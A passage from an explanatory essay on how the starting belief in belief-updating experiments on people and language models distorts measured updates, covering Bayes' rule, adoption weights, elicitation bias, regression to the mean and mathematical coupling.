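# Imposed and self-generated priors in belief-updating experiments: how the starting belief distorts the measured update

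## What a belief-updating experiment measures and where the prior comes from

A belief-updating experiment measures how far an opinion moves when new evidence arrives. The researcher asks what the subject believes about some claim, presents the evidence, and asks again. Psychologists have run these experiments on people since the 1960s, and economists took them up later, mostly to find out whether people change their minds by as much as they should under probability theory. Researchers now also run them on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to learn whether a model's answers respond sensibly to evidence or simply shift when a user insists. Because the result is always the difference between two answers, an odd first answer distorts it just as an odd second one does. Researchers obtain that first answer in different ways.

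Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave language models the records of intensive-care patients and asked for the chance that each patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. Suppose a human doctor faces the same question, with rounder numbers. From the chart, the doctor puts the chance at 10%. Then a test comes back positive. The test is positive for 75% of patients who go on to need a ventilator and 25% of those who do not, so a positive result is three times as likely if the patient will need one. After seeing the result, the doctor raises the estimate to 25%.

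The 10% is the *prior*, the probability or rating that a subject gives a claim before seeing the experiment's evidence. The 25% is the *posterior*, the probability or rating the subject gives after seeing it. The *update*, also called a change score, is the posterior minus the prior, which here is 15 percentage points.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

This doctor has followed Bayes' rule exactly. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

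posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the positive test that is 75/25, or 3. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

The same test result moves other priors by other amounts:

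| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Update in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | +15 | +1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | +25 | +1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | +6.4 | +1.10 |

*Log-odds* are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the test adds the same 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) to the log-odds of every prior. In percentage points, a doctor who starts at 50% moves almost four times as far as one who starts at 90%, though both gave the test the same weight.

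Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used log-odds to test models without knowing the right answers. They compared the change in each model's log-odds after a piece of evidence with the logarithm of the model's own likelihood ratio for that evidence. For a perfect Bayesian, the two would be equal, giving a slope of 1. The ten fairly small models whose slopes they list had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48, so each updated less than its own likelihoods implied.

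When the belief concerns a rate, such as how often a coin lands heads, a single percentage doesn't show how much evidence the belief rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. An observer who began with no view about the coin would predict heads with probability 50% after either record. One more head would raise the first prediction to 60% but the second only to about 51%. Two subjects can therefore report the same prior, see the same evidence, and correctly update by very different amounts.

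### Four ways to get a prior

The simplest way to obtain a prior is to ask participants for it. A *self-generated prior* is a starting belief that the participant produced and the experimenter only recorded. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, used twelve factual statements, including that rhino horn consists of the same protein as hair and nails. Their 603 participants gave the probability that a statement was true, saw a signal that they knew to be right 65% or 90% of the time, and then gave a probability again. The experimenter in such a study knows exactly how strong the evidence is, but not how each participant arrived at the prior. One participant may have read about rhinos last week while another guessed. The recorded prior also contains some noise, and people who start at 10% may differ from people who start at 90% in ways that also affect how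 they update.

Asking people for their prior could also distort the measured update, since someone who has just committed to a number may want to stand by it. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, checked this with a bag of red and blue chips. One group drew a histogram of their beliefs about the bag before seeing any chips, and another group did not. After five chips, the two groups' posteriors were nearly identical. This is reassuring, but people have little reason to defend a belief about chips in a bag, so the result may not extend to beliefs they care about.

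The other methods all produce an *imposed prior*, a starting belief that the experimenter supplied. In the classic laboratory version, the experimenter states a base rate as fact. Suppose there are two urns, one with three-quarters red balls and one with a quarter red. A random device picks the mostly red urn with probability 10%, and somebody draws a red ball from the chosen urn. The chance that it came from the mostly red urn is 25%, by the same arithmetic as the doctor's. The experimenter knows the correct prior and posterior exactly, but not whether the subject started from 10%. Howe and colleagues, following the psychologist David Mandel, complain that researchers typically do not measure the prior and assume that it equals the stated base rate. A subject who distrusts that rate, or only half remembers it, will then appear to handle evidence badly.

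Agranov and Detkova asked people for their priors partly because it is hard to assign different priors to different people. Giving everybody the same prior is straightforward. An experimenter can try to vary priors by showing people different private signals, but this controls the priors only if people update correctly on those signals, and there is extensive evidence that they often do not.

A third method assigns an opinion or a role. The experimenter might tell the doctor to answer as a colleague who thinks this patient is in little danger, or tell a model to assume that a coin lands heads with a certain probability. The experimenter knows the wording of the instruction but may not know what probability the subject takes from it or how firmly the subject holds it. In their strongest instruction, Li and colleagues told their models that the stated probability held regardless of any observations,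 so a perfectly obedient subject would never update. Most role instructions don't specify whether the opinion should change with evidence, so a subject who doesn't update may just be playing the role well.

When the subject is a language model, it is also unclear whose belief the experimenter has recorded. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a disagreement over whether a belief belongs to the model itself, to the model in one conversation, or to a persona it has adopted.

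Finally, the experimenter can attribute to subjects an answer they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to secretly reverse some of the answers participants had just given on a paper survey of moral questions. Of these participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answer. The experimenter knows both the original answer and the planted one, but cannot tell whether a subject who says nothing has accepted the planted view.

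The rate of acceptance varies widely. In *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of false feedback about political attitudes, participants corrected 12% of the planted answers in an experiment on paper and 41% in one on a computer. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible explanation given in the study is that people find it easier to believe that a computer made an error than that the answers on a paper survey changed. On this account, people treat the sheet in front of them as evidence about their own opinions.

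Researchers can plant an answer in a model just by editing the text it reads. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers asked fifteen models to choose between two responses, then congratulated them on preferring the one they had rejected. The original choice was still visible earlier in the conversation. Zeng and Zhang replaced a model's earlier risk estimate with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and left the patient's current record unchanged. Changing the replacement from 10% to 90% raised the final estimate by 26 points on average.

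### Reading a language model's belief

People in experiments usually report a belief as a number, and models can do the same. Smolin and Wilder tested how much such a number conveys. They asked models sixteen questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and estimated the single degree of belief that best accounted for all the answers. One stated probability captured over 90% of that estimate's predictive power in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found that models' decisions in medical diagnosis tasks contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though this gap was small for the strongest models.

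Models also tend to state probabilities that are multiples of five or close to the ends of the scale. If the prior is 100%, favourable evidence cannot raise it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models list five candidate probabilities with weights instead of one number. This reduced the share of answers at the extremes in all fifteen set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points.

A second way to measure a belief is to use the model's token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token before one is chosen. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "a" relative to that of "b" can serve as the belief. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured beliefs this way, after rescaling the probabilities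 to match how often the model was right. Companies often do not disclose these probabilities for their commercial models, but a researcher can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often each answer appears.

These methods give different results. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared their calibration in 23 small and medium-sized models. A method is well calibrated if, for example, answers held with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, repeated sampling was second, and stated percentages were last. In free-form answers, hedging words such as "probably" were better calibrated than token probabilities. Earlier comparisons had reached conflicting conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different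 Confidence* (2026) gives one reason: which method looks better can depend on how a study sets up the comparison, even when the model's answers are the same.

Repeated sampling may not measure the same thing as asking a model for probabilities directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models about travel destinations. A model gave nearly the same choice each time it was asked to name one, but it gave a varied distribution when asked to spread probabilities over the destinations. How often a model repeats its top choice is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it prefers that choice.

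The last method uses a second model to measure the belief. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model read another model's reasoning and score the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The first score served as the prior and the last as the posterior. They chose this method because they did not trust stated confidence or token probabilities, and they got consistent results from several judges. The judge scores how confident the text sounds to a reader, which may differ from the answer the first model would have given if asked.

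The worst mistake in an updating experiment is to measure the prior one way and the posterior another, because this would produce an apparent update without any change of belief. In the three smallest models that Li and colleagues tested, a written record of 64 coin tosses had little effect on the model's stated estimate of the coin. The slope was between 0.02 and 0.32, where 1 would mean that the estimate followed the record fully. In one of those models, the same record strongly affected the token probabilities for the next toss, with a slope of 0.74, while a rate stated in words had almost no effect on them, with a slope of 0.01.

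### Asking again without memory

People remember their earlier answers. In the experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants judged an AI's accuracy on a series of unrelated tasks, and those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. A language model called through a bare programming interface keeps nothing between calls, so an earlier answer can affect a later one only if it is included in the text the model receives.

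Kumaran and colleagues recorded a model's confidence in its first answer, then asked again with that answer either visible or replaced by "xx", a procedure they call "impossible in human participants". Zeng and Zhang similarly compared a model's fresh estimate for a patient with one made while its own previous estimate was visible. Jhang asked for the prior and the posterior in separate calls. The doctor in the example could not be tested in any of these ways without forgetting the earlier estimate.

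The drawback of letting a model state its own prior is that the prior can change from one call to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. A prior from one call is therefore a draw from a range of possible priors, and the call that produces the posterior may have started somewhere else in that range. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that beliefs collected across separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, while the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

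### The martingale property

Before the test result arrives, the doctor can already work out what to expect. With a prior of 10%, the chance of a positive result is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 30%. A positive result would lead to 25%, and a negative one to about 3.6%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.6%, which comes to 10% again. This is the *martingale property*: a Bayesian's expected posterior, by its own lights, equals its prior. Someone who expects the evidence to push them upwards should have moved up already. In symbols, with E for the expected value:

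E[posterior | prior = p] = p

A person should expect new information to leave a belief unchanged on average only if they calculate that average from the same belief. A colleague who thinks this patient's chance is 50% expects a positive result half the time, and so expects the doctor to end up at about 14% on average. Agranov and Detkova found that people understand this. Their participants expected new information to leave another person's belief unchanged on average if the two of them agreed beforehand, and to move it towards their own view if they disagreed.

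He and colleagues turned the property into a test of language models. They fitted a line relating the update to the prior across many questions. An upward slope means that high priors tend to rise and low priors tend to fall. They interpreted this as entrenchment, in which the model's reasoning reinforces its starting belief. They found upward slopes widely across models and subject areas.

However, an update that varies with the prior may reflect the experiment's design rather than an entrenched or stubborn subject. The three doctors in the table reasoned perfectly, yet their updates ranged from 6 to 25 points. This is because all three saw the same positive result, while the martingale property averages over every possible result. Noise in the recorded priors can also distort the relation between prior and update, as can a subject's failure to adopt the prior that the experimenter stated.

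## Why an assigned prior is only partly adopted

An experimenter can tell a participant to start from 90% but cannot be sure that the participant does. Most people and models already have some view of the claim, and their final answers tend to mix that view with the assigned number. If the experimenter measures the update by subtracting the assigned number from the final answer, any shift toward the participant's existing view counts as an update, even if the evidence had no effect.

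### The adoption weight

A straight line describes this mixing well enough to show the problem:

q = a + w·p

Here p is the imposed prior and q is the final answer. The *adoption weight*, w, is the number of points by which the final answer moves for each point of change in the imposed prior, with the evidence held fixed. Everything else goes into a, including the subject's own belief and the effect of the evidence. Subtracting p from both sides gives the update that the experimenter would compute:

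q − p = a − (1 − w)·p

This update has a slope of −(1 − w) when plotted against the imposed prior. The plot is flat only if w is 1, meaning that the subject fully adopted the prior.

Suppose a doctor privately thinks a patient has a 40% chance of needing a ventilator. The experimenter tells the doctor to start from some other number, presents no evidence, and asks for a final estimate. If w is 0.3, the answer is 30% of the imposed number plus 70% of the doctor's own, so a is 0.7 × 40, or 28. An imposed prior of 10% produces an answer of 31%, and one of 90% produces 55%. The computed updates are +21 and −35 points, even though the doctor has learned nothing.

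| Imposed prior | Answer, no evidence | Computed update | Answer, evidence worth +10 | Computed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | +21 | 41% | +31 |
| 30% | 37% | +7 | 47% | +17 |
| 50% | 43% | −7 | 53% | +3 |
| 70% | 49% | −21 | 59% | −11 |
| 90% | 55% | −35 | 65% | −25 |

In the last two columns, the doctor also sees evidence, which raises the answer by 10 points in every row. This is clear from comparing the answers with and without the evidence for the same imposed prior. An experimenter who had only the last two columns might wrongly report that the evidence strongly persuaded the sceptics and backfired on the believers.

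Averaging the updates doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which priors the experimenter chose. With no evidence, the average is −7 points over all five rows but +14 over the first two. The computed update is zero only where the imposed prior equals the doctor's own belief of 40%.

The straight line also has a limitation, because once there is evidence, even a perfect Bayesian who adopts the prior completely will have a w below 1. With the test described earlier, whose likelihood ratio was 3, priors of 10% and 90% lead to posteriors of 25% and 96.4%. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 71, so w is about 0.89. With a likelihood ratio of 25, the gap would be 26 points and w about 0.33. A low w therefore shows partial adoption only if the evidence is weak or absent.

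Log-odds avoid this difficulty, and most studies of stated priors use some version of the following equation:

log-odds of q = δ × log-odds of p + γ × log of the likelihood ratio

A Bayesian who adopts the prior has δ = 1 and γ = 1, however strong the evidence. Values below 1 mean that the subject gives too little weight to the prior (δ) or the evidence (γ). Since the log-odds of 50% are zero, a subject with δ = 0 answers as if the prior had been 50%.

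### Base-rate neglect and conservatism

*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2022) used a well-known problem in which people seem to underuse a stated prior, a tendency psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. A disease affects 15% of the population, and a test gives the right result 80% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Out of 100 people, 12 of the 15 sick ones and 17 of the 85 healthy ones would test positive, so someone with a positive result has a 12 in 29 chance of being sick, or 41%. The common answer is 80%, which ignores how rare the disease is.

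In their laboratory version, which had the same numbers but a more neutral story, more than half of the participants initially ignored the base rate completely. The average answer after a positive signal was 64%. Participants then faced the same problem for 200 rounds and learned the truth after each one, but the average had only fallen to 54% by the end. Another group, who never received the base rate or the test's accuracy and had to learn from the outcomes alone, finished closer to the right answer, at 46%.

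Esponda and colleagues suggest that the stated numbers made people confident in a wrong first answer, so they paid less attention to the outcomes. When the researchers told participants after the first round that their answer was wrong, the final average was 42%. In another variation, participants could stop looking at feedback whenever they liked, and 4% of those with the stated numbers chose to see all 200 rounds, compared with 34% of those without them.

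An answer of 80% could also come from a participant who uses the 15% base rate fully but thinks the test is far more informative than it is. This participant would have to treat a positive result as about 23 times as likely in a sick person, instead of four times, which would be correct for a test with 96% accuracy. If the base rate were 50%, the same participant would answer 96%, while someone who ignored the base rate would still answer 80%. Howe and colleagues make the general point that, with a single-number prior and a single piece of data, it is impossible to tell which of the two the subject has misweighted.

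The opposite pattern, *conservatism*, in which people move away from the prior by less than Bayes' rule requires, has the same ambiguity. Suppose the stated prior is 20%, the likelihood ratio is 4 and a participant answers 35% instead of the correct 50%. The participant may have given the evidence a little over half its proper weight, or may have weighted it correctly but started from 12%. Shavit notes in *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) that conservative answers alone do not show whether people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. Shavit credits 1980 work by Grether for the version of Bayes' rule that gives each a separate weight, but to estimate both weights an experimenter has to vary the prior, the evidence or both.

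Howe and colleagues found another way to separate underweighting the prior from underweighting the evidence, using the histograms that their participants drew. The shape of the final histogram contains more information than a single number would. Underweighting the prior moves the peaks, while underweighting the evidence lowers them. In their third experiment, one group drew its own prior and another received a ready-made one that closely matched the first group's average. The best-fitting weight on the prior, where 1 would be correct, was 0.32 for the group that received it and 0 for the group that drew its own.

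People relied more on an imposed prior than on one they had produced themselves. In the individual results, about 26% of participants almost entirely ignored the prior they received, compared with 44% who ignored the prior they had just drawn. However, the participants who drew their own had no information about the bag, so their priors were little more than guesses, which are easy to drop after seeing five chips.

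### Misreporting a prior just heard

Some of the shortfall arises when people report a belief, before they see any evidence. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, told students that a computer would choose a red urn with a probability such as 2 in 10, and otherwise a blue one. Before showing any balls, they asked the students for the chance that the urn was red, which was the number the students had just read.

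In the version with full information about payment, 41.5% of the answers were wrong. The error rate was 24.6% when the stated prior was 50% and 52.8% when it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%. Wrong answers were off by 17 points on average. For the priors other than 50%, 28.3% of answers lay between the stated prior and 50% or at exactly 50%, while 17.2% were closer to the nearer end of the scale than the stated prior was.

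The cause seems to have been the payment rule, which economists had designed to reward honesty. A student who reported a probability q of red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue. Suppose the true chance of red is 80%. An honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. Moving the report towards 50% therefore lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and it looks like a good trade to anyone who compares the 15-point gain if the urn is blue with the 5-point loss if it is red, but ignores that red is four times as likely. One student wrote that they stuck to 50–50 because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer chose.

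Danz and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the payoff numbers. When students knew only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, error rates fell to 17.9% for a prior of 50% and 22.5% for other priors. In another version, students learned the payoffs gradually through feedback, and the error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to about 34% in the last two. The students could evidently read and repeat a probability, but many stopped doing so once they learned the payoffs.

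In the online appendices to the published version, Danz and colleagues fit a model that is the adoption-weight line under another name:

report = (1 − α) × true belief + α × centre

When the payoff numbers were displayed, α was 0.223, so w was about 0.78. Subjects given a prior of 20% would then report about 27% on average, and the report minus the stated prior would have a slope of about −0.22 against the stated prior before anyone had seen a ball. Without the payoff numbers, α was 0.034, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pull toward 50% was also stronger for priors further from 50%: α was 0.149 for priors of 30% and 70%, and 0.289 for 20% and 80%. According to the appendices, such a pull could lead a researcher to reject Bayesian updating even for a subject who updates perfectly.

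*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) concludes that the bias towards the centre substantially distorts what researchers infer from reported beliefs. A later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* found the same bias, but it reanalysed the original data, so it cannot show whether new participants would behave the same way. The problem may extend beyond this one payment rule. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of experimental tests, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

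### Updating from the reported prior

If people report an assigned prior inaccurately, an experimenter can still record what they report and measure the update from there. Barron (2019), in *Belief Updating*, did this with 222 participants in London and Berlin. A computer chose one of two urns, one holding five blue balls and three red, the other three blue and five red. Participants were told the prior probability that it had chosen a particular urn, reported their belief, and reported it again after each of five draws. Each participant did this for five different priors, ranging from 1/6 to 5/6.

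Barron also tried to remove the kind of distortion that payment rules cause. In a separate task, participants reported probabilities they already knew, such as the chance that a random number from 1 to 100 would be 75 or less. Barron used these answers to estimate how each person's reports differed from the true probabilities, and corrected the reports in the urn task accordingly.

In an ordinary regression, the estimated weight on the prior belief, δ, was between 0.86 and 0.93, which looks like mild base-rate neglect. But this regression uses each participant's previous report as the prior, and differences in how people respond to information affect both that report and the next one, which can bias the estimate. Barron therefore used an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that affects the previous report but is unrelated to how the participant responds to information. The instrument was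 the belief a Bayesian would hold given the assigned prior and the balls drawn so far, which depend only on the experimenter and chance. With this method, δ was between 0.99 and 1.00 and the weights on the evidence were also close to 1, so the apparent neglect came from the ordinary regression.

These estimates exclude the participants who often updated in the wrong direction after a draw (about 18% of the sample), as well as individual rounds containing such a mistake. Barron reports similar results with everyone included. Individuals also differed widely from the averages.

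A δ of 1 does not establish that Barron's participants fully adopted their assigned priors. A participant might hear a prior of 5/6, or 83.3%, but report 75%. A blue ball then multiplies the odds by 5/3, from 3:1 to 5:1, and the participant reports 83.3%, which is a perfect update from 75%. If all of a participant's reports understate the log-odds in this way, the instrumental-variable estimate is still 1, because it compares the later report with the earlier one and the shrinkage cancels out. An experimenter who instead subtracted the assigned prior from the later report would find an update of zero, and might conclude that this participant had ignored the ball.

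Barron's result is therefore good evidence that people can update properly from the belief they report, but it is less informative about how closely that belief matches the assigned number. The contrast with the disease problem also remains unexplained, because the two experiments differed in several ways: Barron's participants stated the prior before updating, saw much weaker evidence and were given five different priors.

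### Risk estimates supplied to a language model

Zeng and Zhang made the clearest measurement of w in a language model by replacing the model's earlier estimate of a patient's ventilator risk with each of five numbers in turn. The model's final estimate was about 26 points higher when the supplied prior was 90% than when it was 10%. Across 4,574 snapshots of patients' records, each 10-point increase in the supplied prior raised the final estimate by 3.05 points on average.

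They repeated the experiment with a separate set of patients, changing the question to whether the patient would need drugs to raise blood pressure. The effect was 2.89 points per 10, or 24.5 points from one end of the range to the other.

An increase of 3.05 points per 10 means that w is about 0.3. Zeng and Zhang do not report a slope for the change score, but it would be 0.305 − 1, or about −0.7, and the blood-pressure experiment gives nearly the same figure. The model's answers were 26 points higher after a supplied 90% than after a supplied 10%, but its computed updates would be about 54 points lower. A researcher with only the change scores would see the model revise high estimates sharply downwards and low estimates sharply upwards from identical patient records.

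The five answers rose or stayed level with each increase in the supplied prior in only 70% of the snapshots. In the rest, a higher prior led to a lower answer at least once, so a straight line with w = 0.3 describes the average much better than it describes any one patient.

Zeng and Zhang also report that misleading priors increased the model's error. When the supplied number was 90% for a patient who did not need a ventilator within 24 hours, or 10% for one who did, the average absolute error was 0.588. With the two numbers swapped, it was 0.326. This difference of 0.262 is the same 26-point effect, because swapping 10% and 90% for any patient changes the absolute error by exactly the distance between the model's two answers.

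All of these numbers come from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The model's own assessments listed evidence for and against deterioration, but Zeng and Zhang left those fields empty in the assessments they supplied. A bare number might have less influence than one with reasons, and stronger models might treat it differently.

#### Seeing its own earlier estimate

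In a more natural comparison, the model estimated each patient's risk twice, once from the record alone and once from the record and its own previous assessment. The two estimates differed by 15 points on average, and those made with the earlier assessment were 9.5 points higher overall. Including the earlier assessment increased the absolute error in 46% of snapshots, reduced it in 30% and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 points. It rose in all eight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

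This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with supplied priors. Half of the snapshots came from patients who never needed a ventilator, and the others counted as positive only if ventilation began within 24 hours, so at most half could be positive. When most outcomes are negative, a general rise in the estimates tends to increase the average absolute error, whatever caused the rise. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors and is best when stated probabilities match real frequencies, barely changed, from 0.281 to 0.284. Some of the apparent harm may therefore reflect a general rise in the estimates rather than attachment to earlier answers.

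Zeng and Zhang told Qwen3-8B either to assess the current record first or to treat the earlier assessment as possibly wrong and out of date. Each instruction only slightly reduced the pull towards the earlier estimate, by less than 1.5 points. Neither reduced the average error, and the second slightly increased it.

One control in the same study shows how partial adoption can go unnoticed. The researchers gave the model its previous assessment and said that no new measurements were available, and its estimate did not change. Because the prior was the model's own belief, the estimate would have stayed the same whether the model adopted the prior fully or partly. Mixing 30% of a number with 70% of the same number returns that number, and the same holds for every value of w. This control therefore cannot measure how the model would treat a prior that it disagreed with.

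### When partial adoption is reasonable

The right weight, w, on an assigned prior depends on where the number came from, so a subject who only partly adopts it has not necessarily made a mistake. If a random device chose the urn and the experimenter states its probabilities honestly, the subject has no better information and w should be 1 before any evidence arrives. If a doctor puts the probability of a disease at 40% and a colleague who has examined the same patient says 90%, the doctor should probably move part of the way. If the doctor knows that the 90% came from a roulette wheel, w should be 0, although such numbers can still pull estimates towards them, which psychologists call anchoring.

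Some experiments leave it unclear which of these situations the subject is in. Howe and colleagues, for instance, presented the assigned prior as the impression of a previous participant who had done the task several times. Subjects who gave it less than full weight may have been treating it as a stranger's opinion.

Even an honestly stated base rate may deserve less than full weight if the subject remembers it imprecisely. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, showed people a series of eight beads from a hidden box and asked for a new estimate after each one. Their results supported a model in which people have a noisy internal record of their previous belief. An extreme value in that record is partly due to noise, so the best response is to discount it. The model also predicts that people whose answers vary more neglect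 the prior more, and the data fitted this prediction.

Such discounting compounds over a long experiment. In one of Ashinoff and colleagues' simulations, each update multiplies the previous log-odds by 0.88. After eight beads, the starting belief would have a weight of 0.88⁸, or about 0.36. Even a subject who fully adopted an assigned prior and discounted it only slightly at each step could therefore end up giving it about a third of its original weight.

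One can argue that the weight Zeng and Zhang's model gave to an earlier estimate (w = 0.3) was too high or that it was too low. At the last snapshot, 24 hours after the patient entered intensive care, the current record summarised the previous 24 hours and so covered the whole stay. An earlier estimate could add little to it, which suggests a weight near zero, and Zeng and Zhang accordingly treat the effect as a failure of reliability. On the other hand, they instructed the model to maintain or revise the earlier assessment in light of new evidence. A model that followed this literally would start from the supplied number and move only as far as the new measurements justified, which could mean a weight much closer to 1.

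The model also had no information showing that the researchers had invented the number. To decide whether it gave the number too much weight, we would have to judge how it should have interpreted the number. But a w of 0.3 produces the artifact in the change score, a slope of −0.7, whether or not that weight was reasonable.

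## How noise and design create a slope between prior and update

Recording a subject's own prior avoids partial adoption, because the subject has no assigned number to adopt. But people and models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and this noise alone can make high priors appear to fall and low priors appear to rise.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose a large group of doctors estimate the same patient's risk. Their real beliefs average 50%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. Each report contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, so a doctor who really believes 70% might report 64% one time and 77% another. A researcher asks each doctor for the estimate twice and provides no evidence in between.

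Of the doctors who report 90% the first time, some really believe 90%, some believe 80% and reported too high a number, and some believe 100% and reported too low a number. Far more doctors believe 80% than 100%, so most of the errors in this group are upward, and the group's real beliefs average only 82%. The noise in the second reports is new and averages zero, so those reports also average 82%. The doctors seem to have become 8 points less confident, though none of them has changed their mind. The same effect, called *regression to the mean*, makes the doctors who first report 10% report 18% on average the second time.

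The size of the effect depends on *reliability*, the share of the variance in recorded priors that reflects real differences in belief. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so real beliefs contribute 400 and noise 100, and the reliability is 400/500, or 0.8. Doctors who report a number 40 points above the mean therefore hold beliefs that are, on average, 32 points above it (0.8 × 40).

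To derive the slope, write b for a doctor's real belief, and e₁ and e₂ for the noise in the two reports:

first report = b + e₁

second report = b + e₂

update = e₂ − e₁

The real belief cancels out of the update, but e₁ remains, with a minus sign. A regression slope is the covariance of two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. The update and the first report have only e₁ in common, so their covariance is minus the variance of the noise:

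slope = −var(e) / (var(b) + var(e)) = reliability − 1

For the doctors this is −0.2. The same artifact has misled medical researchers. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials of blood-pressure drugs in which the patients with the highest initial readings improved the most. Researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) uses typical blood-pressure figures, with a standard deviation of 13.6 between people and 9.1 within one person. These give a reliability of about 0.69, so noise alone would produce a slope of −0.31.

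Noise matters more when beliefs differ less. If the doctors' real beliefs had a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same as the noise in their reports, the reliability would be 0.5 and the slope −0.5.

Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980), in *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change*, showed that if real beliefs stay the same, a group chosen for its extreme first reports regresses towards the mean on the second report and then stops. The doctors who first reported 90% would average 82% on the second report and every later one. A researcher can therefore choose participants by their first report and measure change from the second.

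The artifact returns if the researcher selects participants again. Among doctors who reported 90% and then 50%, the third report would average about 68%, so this group would move away from the overall mean. Real changes in belief can produce other patterns. If beliefs drift and old influences fade, an extreme group keeps moving towards the mean. But if early differences build on themselves, the group starts to move away again after the second report.

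### Mathematical coupling

*Mathematical coupling* is the correlation between a prior and an update that arises because researchers calculate the update by subtracting the prior from the posterior. If they replaced every posterior with a random number, with the same spread as the priors, the slope of the update against the prior would be −1 and the correlation would be −0.71, as Chiolero and colleagues show. This happens even without measurement error.

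Coupling often accompanies regression to the mean, but plotting the second report directly against the first separates them. The prior appears on only one axis, so there is no coupling. But the slope for the doctors is still 0.8, when it should be 1 for people who have not changed their minds. Fontanari and Santos say that coupling comes from how researchers calculate change, while regression to the mean comes from how they measure.

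Coupling alone doesn't make stable beliefs look unstable. If the reports contain no noise and nobody's belief changes, every update is zero and so is the slope. A slope of −1 in noiseless reports means that the priors carry no information about the posteriors, so people have abandoned their starting beliefs entirely.

This creates a problem for a common test in which researchers shuffle the posteriors among the participants and check whether the original slope differs from the slopes in the shuffled data. Shuffling gives a slope of about −1 when the priors and posteriors have similar spreads. Fontanari and Santos point out that this is a strange baseline, since it assumes an extremely strong treatment effect. In a belief experiment, a slope that differed from the shuffled slopes would show only that people's posteriors were related to their priors.

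### Priors that don't match the truth

Imposed priors can create a slope even if the subject adopts them fully, reports them without noise and updates perfectly. The martingale property holds only if signals arrive as often as the prior predicts. An experimenter who assigns priors without regard to which claims are true breaks this condition.

Suppose half of the claims in an experiment are true. The experimenter randomly assigns each claim a prior of 10% or 90%, then provides a signal that is right 75% of the time. If the 10% prior were accurate, 30% of the signals for those claims would be positive. But half of those claims are true, so half of their signals are positive and the posteriors average 14.3% instead of 10%.

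| Assigned prior | Posterior after a positive signal | Posterior after a negative signal | Average posterior | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 14.3% | +4.3 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% | 85.7% | −4.3 |

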